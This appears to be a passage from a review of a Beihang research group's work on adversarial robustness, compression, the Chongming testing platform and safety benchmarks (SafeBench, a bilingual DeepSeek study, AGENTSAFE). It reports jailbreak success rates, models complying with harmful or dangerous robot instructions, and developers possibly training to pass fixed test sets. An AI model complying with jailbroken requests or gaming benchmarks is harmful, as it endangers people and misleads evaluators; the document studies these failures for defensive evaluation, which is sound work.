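The next step adds an attacker. As in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation of adversarial examples, an attacker who can shift each of d input values by ε can lower the correct score of a linear classifier with weights θ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the developer caps the size of θ at Θ, measured by a p-norm (p = 1 is the sum of absolute weights, p = 2 the ordinary length). The sum of absolute weights can then reach Θ·d^(1−1/p). A lemma from earlier work shows that the complexity under attack is at most

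R(F) + εΘ · d^(1−1/p) / √n

and at least a constant fraction of this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. With p = 2, the factor containing d is therefore about 55, while with p = 1 it is 1, however large the image. Capping the sum of absolute weights also tends to push many of them to zero.

The team then derived a similar upper bound for a simplified Transformer block. The attack term in this bound depends on limits on the absolute values of the weights but not on image size. Finally, the team counted the weights in each trained network that were smaller than 1% of the largest one. PVTv2 and CoAtNet had the highest share of these small weights, and ResNets had a much lower share. Within CoAtNet, the attention layers were the sparsest.

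Only the bounds are mathematical results. The links from attention to sparsity and from sparsity to the scores in the table are correlations. The bounds also concern new images under the same kind of attack used in training, whereas the Transformers' advantage appeared under different kinds. Under the training attack, the dense ResNet beat the sparse PVTv2. A small sum of absolute weights is also different from a large share of relatively small weights.

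The team's follow-up experiments modestly support the theory. Penalising large absolute weights in a ResNet improved robust generalization by about 2 points, but the gap to some Transformers was 10 to 20 points, and stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy. CoAtNet variants with three, one and no attention stages scored 30.30%, 26.69% and 27.64% under all attacks, so robustness did not rise steadily with the number of attention stages. Reducing PVTv2's patch size from four pixels to one lowered its score from 33.54% to 21.10%, although the network still used attention. Sparsity may be part of the explanation, but patch size clearly matters too.

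### Two defences inside the network

Two of the group's earlier papers had tried to make a network's hidden layers more stable. Chongzhi Zhang, Aishan Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how much a neuron's response shifts between a clean image and its adversarial copy. For a neuron F with D output values, its sensitivity over N pairs of images is

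σ(F) = (1/N) · Σ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / D

The bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The defence picks the most sensitive neurons in a layer and trains them to respond more similarly to both versions. The main finding was that established forms of adversarial training also lower neuron sensitivity, which may be part of how they work.

In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019), Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu and colleagues trained networks by adding harmful noise to the hidden layers instead of the image. Training already computes how the loss changes with each hidden layer's output. Their method uses those gradients to choose noise that raises the loss, then adds it on the next pass through the network. This requires little extra computation, and the finished network runs without the noise. They found that adding noise to the early layers was enough,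 because those layers mattered most for robustness.

Both papers reported better results than adversarial training, against attacks that included projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner method. Neither paper's tests included AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, so the reported advantage may not hold against stronger attacks.

### What compression changes

Phones and cameras often run compressed networks, so tests of the full-size version may not apply to them. Quantization replaces each stored number r with a whole number:

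Q = round(r/S) − Z, and later r′ = S · (Q + Z)

S is the step size and Z is a shift. With S = 0.1 and Z = 0, the number 0.237 is stored as 2 and converted back to 0.2. Eight bits allow 256 values, and two bits allow only four. A binary network uses one bit per weight, so each weight is either +1 or −1 and takes 1/32 of the usual memory. Qin, Gong, Liu and colleagues published a method for training binary image networks in 2020, and a binary version of the language model BERT followed in 2022.

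In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Aishan Liu and colleagues (2023) tested four CNN architectures on ImageNet, using three quantization methods at two, four, six and eight bits. They did not test binary networks. Twelve of the 48 combinations failed to train properly. The table shows results for ResNet-50 quantized with LSQ. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across different ways of decoding and resizing the images.

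| Bits | Clean accuracy | Under projected gradient descent | Under all attacks | Under natural corruptions | Spread under system noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 69.83 | 48.25 | 11.12 | 29.64 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 76.99 | 37.78 | 7.22 | 39.48 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 77.36 | 30.90 | 4.38 | 40.04 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 77.54 | 27.99 | 3.48 | 40.06 | 1.69 |
| 32 (original) | 76.63 | 25.28 | 3.01 | 40.37 | 0.49 |

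Lowering a model's numerical precision made it more robust to attacks but less robust to natural corruptions and system noise. The extra damage from natural corruptions was serious only at two bits. System noise affected every quantized version, with little difference between four and eight bits. The worst resizing method, which copies the nearest pixel, lowered the scores of two-bit ResNet-18 models by about 7 points.

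Part of the improvement under attack may not be real. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker has to substitute an approximation. If the approximation points the wrong way, the attack fails even though a harmful change to the input exists. This happened with the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later broke.

Some of the results fit this suspicion. Under projected gradient descent, a two-bit ResNet-18 made with LSQ scored 33.01%, against 26.61% for one made with DoReFa. Under all attacks combined, LSQ scored 3.73% and DoReFa 5.55%, so the first test had made LSQ look safer than it was. However, low precision still came out ahead in the combined test, which includes AutoAttack and its gradient-free component. Some of the gain may therefore be real, though attacks designed specifically for quantized networks could reduce it. The gain also appeared only at the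 smallest attack budgets, since accuracy fell almost to zero at the larger ones, so developers should not count on quantization as a defence.

By 2026 the group was also working on quantized language models. *First-Order Error Matters*, which Qin co-authored with Liu, describes a way to correct quantization errors, meant to keep a compressed model close to the original. The goal is accuracy rather than robustness, and a perfect correction would also preserve the original model's weaknesses.

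## Testing AI systems: the Chongming platform, standards and multimodal models

RobustART compared designs rather than finished products. Liu's group built the Chongming (重明) platform so that developers could test how robust a particular model is. The group later wrote tests for models that handle language as well as images, for which the main worry is harmful answers.

### What Chongming does

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform and the measurements it is based on. Liu was a corresponding author, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published the paper in 2023.

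A user submits a model packaged with Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so the model can be written in Python, Java, C or another language. The attack module alters the test images, the prediction module runs the model on them, and the evaluation module computes the scores. Users can add their own attacks, defences and metrics. They can also use a simulator to test a model in settings such as driving and automatic check-out. According to Liu's website, the platform also generates a report that explains the results.

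The website lists more than 20 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of noise, more than 30 evaluation algorithms, over 60 vision models and over 30 language models. Guo and colleagues count only 15 attacks and 23 metrics, so the website probably describes a later version. The project document from the Beihang University DIG Lab also describes planned demonstrations on speech recognition and text sentiment analysis, but the experiments in the paper cover only image classification.

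The group claims on the website that Chongming is now part of a platform that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology uses to test AI algorithms, and that the group has assessed algorithms and systems from 15 leading AI companies. It names none of the companies there and gives no results, so readers cannot tell which systems it tested, how they performed or whether anyone fixed a fault. Only the ministry or the companies could confirm these claims.

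### Why test the test images?

Since a weak attack can make a model look robust, Guo and colleagues combine metrics for the test images with metrics for the model. Six image metrics measure how visible the changes are and how much of the network's behaviour the images trigger. The others measure the model's accuracy, confidence and response to corruptions, and how much an image must change before the model gives a different answer.

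One of the image metrics is k-multisection neuron coverage. The tester first records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training images, then divides that range into k equal sections (100 in the paper). The score is

coverage = sections reached by the test images, summed over all neurons / (k × number of neurons)

If two neurons each have a range from 0 to 10 divided into five equal sections, there are ten sections in total. Test images that produce outputs of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.1 in the first neuron reach two of its sections. If they also reach four sections of the second, coverage is 6/10, or 60%.

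On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, images from the one-step fast gradient sign method reached 56.7% of the sections, while images from projected gradient descent reached 86.6%. A tester who used only the fast gradient sign method would have left much more of the network's normal range untested.

Coverage can reveal a gap in a test, but it is a poor way to rank attacks by strength. On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, one version of projected gradient descent had 90.2% coverage and left accuracy at 51.5%. A black-box attack called NAttack had slightly lower coverage, 88.9%, but reduced accuracy to zero.

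The model metrics can disagree too. Empirical boundary distance measures how far an image must move in random directions before the network's prediction changes. On ImageNet, this distance was 35.2 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.1 for one with adversarial training, which makes the ordinary network look safer. A second version of the metric counts the steps a deliberate attack needs, and the adversarially trained network did better on it, at 3.9 steps against 2.2. The first version is useful for random noise but is weak evidence about an attacker who can choose the direction.

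The choice of attack matters even more. The ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 70.6% of adversarial images that the team had designed on a different network, but none when the team attacked it directly. Guo and colleagues recommend testing models with white-box and black-box attacks, several ways of limiting changes to the image, and natural corruptions.

Some of their conclusions do not match their tables. They write that attacks that limit the change to each colour value are the hardest to see, but the ℓ1 attacks are less visible on all three of their visibility metrics. Combining metrics is sensible, but the paper does not show that a high total score predicts fewer failures in use.

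### Liu, Beihang and Chinese standards

Two of the framework's ten authors, Wei Bao and Jian Dong, list an affiliation with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body that works on technical standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, a third author, Wenjun Wu of Beihang, led the Model and Algorithm Working Group of China's AI standards subcommittee, which dates from August 2020. The group's deputy leaders came from the companies Baidu and Megvii.

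The subcommittee belongs to TC 28, the national committee for information technology. (SESEC's description confuses it with TC260, the committee for information security.) The working group's projects included a specification for assessing deep learning algorithms and a series of standards on model compression. Liu's group also works on both subjects, so ideas from the Beihang research may have reached the standards through Wu, Bao or Dong. But they hold these posts, and co-authoring a paper with them does not give Liu a role in writing standards.

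Liu's own role is much harder to establish. TC260's 2023 white paper on AI security standardisation does not list Beihang as a writing body or Liu as an author. This is only weak evidence against a role, because experts can comment on drafts or advise working groups without being named as authors, and a white paper is not a standard. Chinese national standards usually list their drafters, so Liu's name in one would be better evidence. Two relevant standards are GB/T 42888-2023, on the security of machine learning algorithms, and GB/T 45225-2025, on evaluating deep learning algorithms.

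More recent projects raise the same difficulty. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists Beihang among the partners of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in FlagSafe, a platform for attacking, defending and inspecting large models. Several groups at Beihang could have contributed, so the listing does not establish that Liu's did. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), compiled with research institutes and companies, followed in September. It covers risks from AI agents and loss of human control, which go well beyond what Chongming measures.

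The evidence that Liu's group uses Chinese standards is firmer. The group based its test of the DeepSeek models, described below, on TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI services.

### SafeBench

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Chongming mainly tests whether a model still labels an altered picture correctly, but a multimodal model can also fail by understanding a harmful request correctly and carrying it out. The group and its co-authors designed *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) to measure how often this happens. Xianglong Liu was one of three corresponding authors.

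The team drew on companies' usage policies and asked ten language models which risks were the most serious. It sorted the answers into eight categories and 23 sub-categories, including physical harm, hate speech, fraud and bad health advice. The models then wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each sub-category. GPT-4o scored each request on whether it was feasible, how harmful it was and whether it suited a multimodal model. The team kept the best 100 in each sub-category, or 2,300 in all.

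Each request needed a matching picture. One model wrote a description of the picture, an image generator drew it, and another model described the result. If the two descriptions did not match, the system revised the picture and tried again. The team also made spoken versions with male and female voices.

To judge the answers, it used a "jury" of five small open language models:

1. Each juror receives a persona, such as a wise elder, to vary the points of view.
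2. Working alone, each juror labels the answer safe or unsafe, gives it a threat score from 0 to 5 and explains why.
3. The jurors read one another's opinions and may change their own.
4. A majority vote decides the label, and the average of the five scores measures severity.

The severity score is useful because an answer that gives full instructions for a weapon does more harm than one that recommends a book on the subject, though both count as unsafe.

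The team tested 21 models. The six commercial models gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of requests on average, and the 15 open ones to 28.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, had the lowest rate, at 0.7%. Rates among the open models ranged from 1.2% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Vision to 55.1% for Qwen2-VL-2B, so openness alone does not explain the gap. Commercial services may also filter requests outside the model, which would lower their rates.

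In five of the six groups the team compared, multimodal models were less safe than the language models they were built on. Ying and colleagues suggest that training a model to handle images can weaken its earlier safety training. Models also gave more unsafe answers when the picture matched the request than when it was blank, random or unrelated. Larger models were safer within the two families tested, but that is too few to establish a general rule.

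The audio result needs more caution. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 12–15% of spoken requests, and to about 58% when the team added text. The team attributes the rise to the combination of speech and text, but the added text also told the model to comply, and that instruction alone could explain the rise.

### DeepSeek in two languages

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Liu, tested four models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers came from Beihang, two other universities and the security company 360. The models were V3, a general language model; R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering; VL2, which takes images and text; and Janus-Pro-7B, which the team tested as an image generator.

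For V3 and R1, the team wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to direct requests. The team left out a fifth category, on services with high security needs, because judging it takes specialist knowledge.

| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of core socialist values | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 59.5 |
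| Discrimination | 14.1 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 66.1 |
| Average | 9.3 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 62.2 |

Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages. But nearly all of it comes from R1, whose average is 40 points higher in English, while V3's is only about 4 points higher. For commercial misconduct, V3 did slightly worse in Chinese. The most likely explanation is that R1's safety training carried over poorly to English.

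The first category includes subversion of state power as well as terrorism and violence. An answer can therefore count as unsafe because it breaks Chinese content rules, even if people elsewhere would consider it ordinary political speech. The figures measure compliance with China's requirements and do not transfer directly to other countries.

The team attributes R1's worse results to its visible reasoning. That may be right, but R1 and V3 were also trained differently, and V3 did worse when the team used jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer when its safety training should make it refuse. With jailbreaks, V3 gave unsafe answers in 95–100% of cases in many categories, and R1 typically in 80–95%. If visible reasoning were the main weakness, R1 should have done worse on jailbreaks too.

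Harmful text drawn as an image succeeded against VL2 about 20 percentage points more often than a picture that illustrated the request. VL2 often answered the illustrated requests with meaningless repeated words, which the judging model counted as safe, so Ying and colleagues point out that the low unsafe rate reflects poor understanding of images rather than good safety training. Janus-Pro-7B produced unsafe pictures for 43.7% of prompts, compared with 39.9% for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The difference was largest for sexual content, at 74% against 47%.

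Ying and colleagues call their study the first comprehensive safety evaluation of the DeepSeek models. A month earlier, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) had tested R1 and V3 against the same Chinese requirements, though only in Chinese. The newer study mainly added the comparison with English and the two image models.

### Dangerous instructions for robots

The group's 2020 attack on embodied agents altered the objects around them. *AGENTSAFE* (Aishan Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which lists Xianglong Liu among its 11 authors, instead tests agents with dangerous instructions. The team placed agents in 45 simulated rooms and gave them 1,350 instructions that, if carried out, would harm a person, the surroundings or the agent itself. It then altered each one with six known jailbreak methods, which produced another 8,100 instructions.

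The table shows how often each model refused the original instructions (before the arrow) and the altered ones (after it). The last column gives the share of ordinary household tasks the agent completed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harm to people | Damage to surroundings | Harm to the agent | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4V | 90.0 → 58.3 | 27.6 → 16.8 | 33.3 → 14.6 | 4.7 |
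| GPT-4o | 84.7 → 84.9 | 11.6 → 48.3 | 21.8 → 48.3 | 67.1 |
| Grok 2 | 60.2 → 64.9 | 4.2 → 11.4 | 7.8 → 8.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 46.4 → 61.7 | 3.6 → 24.7 | 5.1 → 26.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.2 → 55.4 | 2.4 → 14.8 | 4.5 → 14.8 | 70.1 |

The models refused requests to harm people much more often than requests to damage property. Jailbreaks reduced refusals only with GLM-4V, although the team writes that they reduced refusals significantly. The other four models refused more often when jailbreaks were used, perhaps because the odd wording made the requests look suspicious.

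The agents carried out few of the dangerous tasks, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. GLM-4V completed none of the tasks that would harm a person, but it also completed fewer than 5% of the ordinary ones. The simulator also does not support every action. The team plans tests on physical robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that benchmarks of this kind still rely mostly on household simulators.

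The group has also published several papers on jailbreaking language, multimodal and image-generating models.

### Can models judge other models?

People can't read tens of thousands of answers at reasonable cost, so all three benchmarks use language models as judges. The SafeBench team acknowledged that a single judge can be biased or make things up, and designed its jury in response. It compared the jury's verdicts with those of five volunteers, using Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

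kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The team reports a kappa of 0.89, which is high. A jury and a person would reach that value if, for example, they agreed on 95% of answers and chance would give 55% (0.40/0.45). But the reported value comes from a smaller set of ten sub-categories, and five volunteers cannot represent every view of what is harmful.

Discussion also raised the average kappa between individual jurors and the final verdict from 0.37 to 0.61. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign of better judgement, but kappa would also rise if jurors just adopted the majority's view. All five jurors had helped to write the test requests, so the jury may miss the kinds of harm that the requests leave out.

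The group has not used the jury consistently. AgentSafe used GPT-4 as its only judge, although GPT-4o was one of the models under test. The DeepSeek study used two judging models for text. People checked all of R1's and V3's answers to the jailbreaks but only samples of the other answers. Even so, reading samples exposed VL2's meaningless answers.

### How long does a test stay useful?

SafeBench has a fixed set of requests, so once the set is public, developers can train a model to refuse them without making it safer in general. The set is also a poor measure of how a model responds to determined users. Qwen-VL-Chat gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the original SafeBench requests, far fewer than two other open models. Under three jailbreak methods, its rate rose to between 50% and 68%, and its advantage over those models largely disappeared.

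Ying and colleagues answer that others can build new attacks from their requests and extend the dataset automatically, though this helps only if someone keeps doing it. They also admit that 100 requests per sub-category may be too few, and they left out some sensitive requests, such as malicious ones about national leaders.

The models have also changed. *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, has since tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, successors to models in SafeBench. The DeepSeek figures describe systems from the winter of 2024–25 and should not be used to rate the company's current models.

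A later test also found a contrast between direct and disguised requests. In July 2026 the company Dongbi and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a test of 38 models on 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, while disguised requests succeeded between 26.5% and 53.8% of the time, depending on the kind, as Shen Chunlei (2026) reported in *China Science Daily*. The questions differ from those in the DeepSeek study, so the figures do not show whether models have improved.

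The Dongbi team concluded that a fixed test cannot reflect real risks for long, and recommended continual attacks and retesting. The team also found that 55.1% of the answers the models did give were both fairly reliable and at high risk of misuse. As models become more capable, testers therefore need to measure how useful harmful answers would be, as well as how often models refuse.
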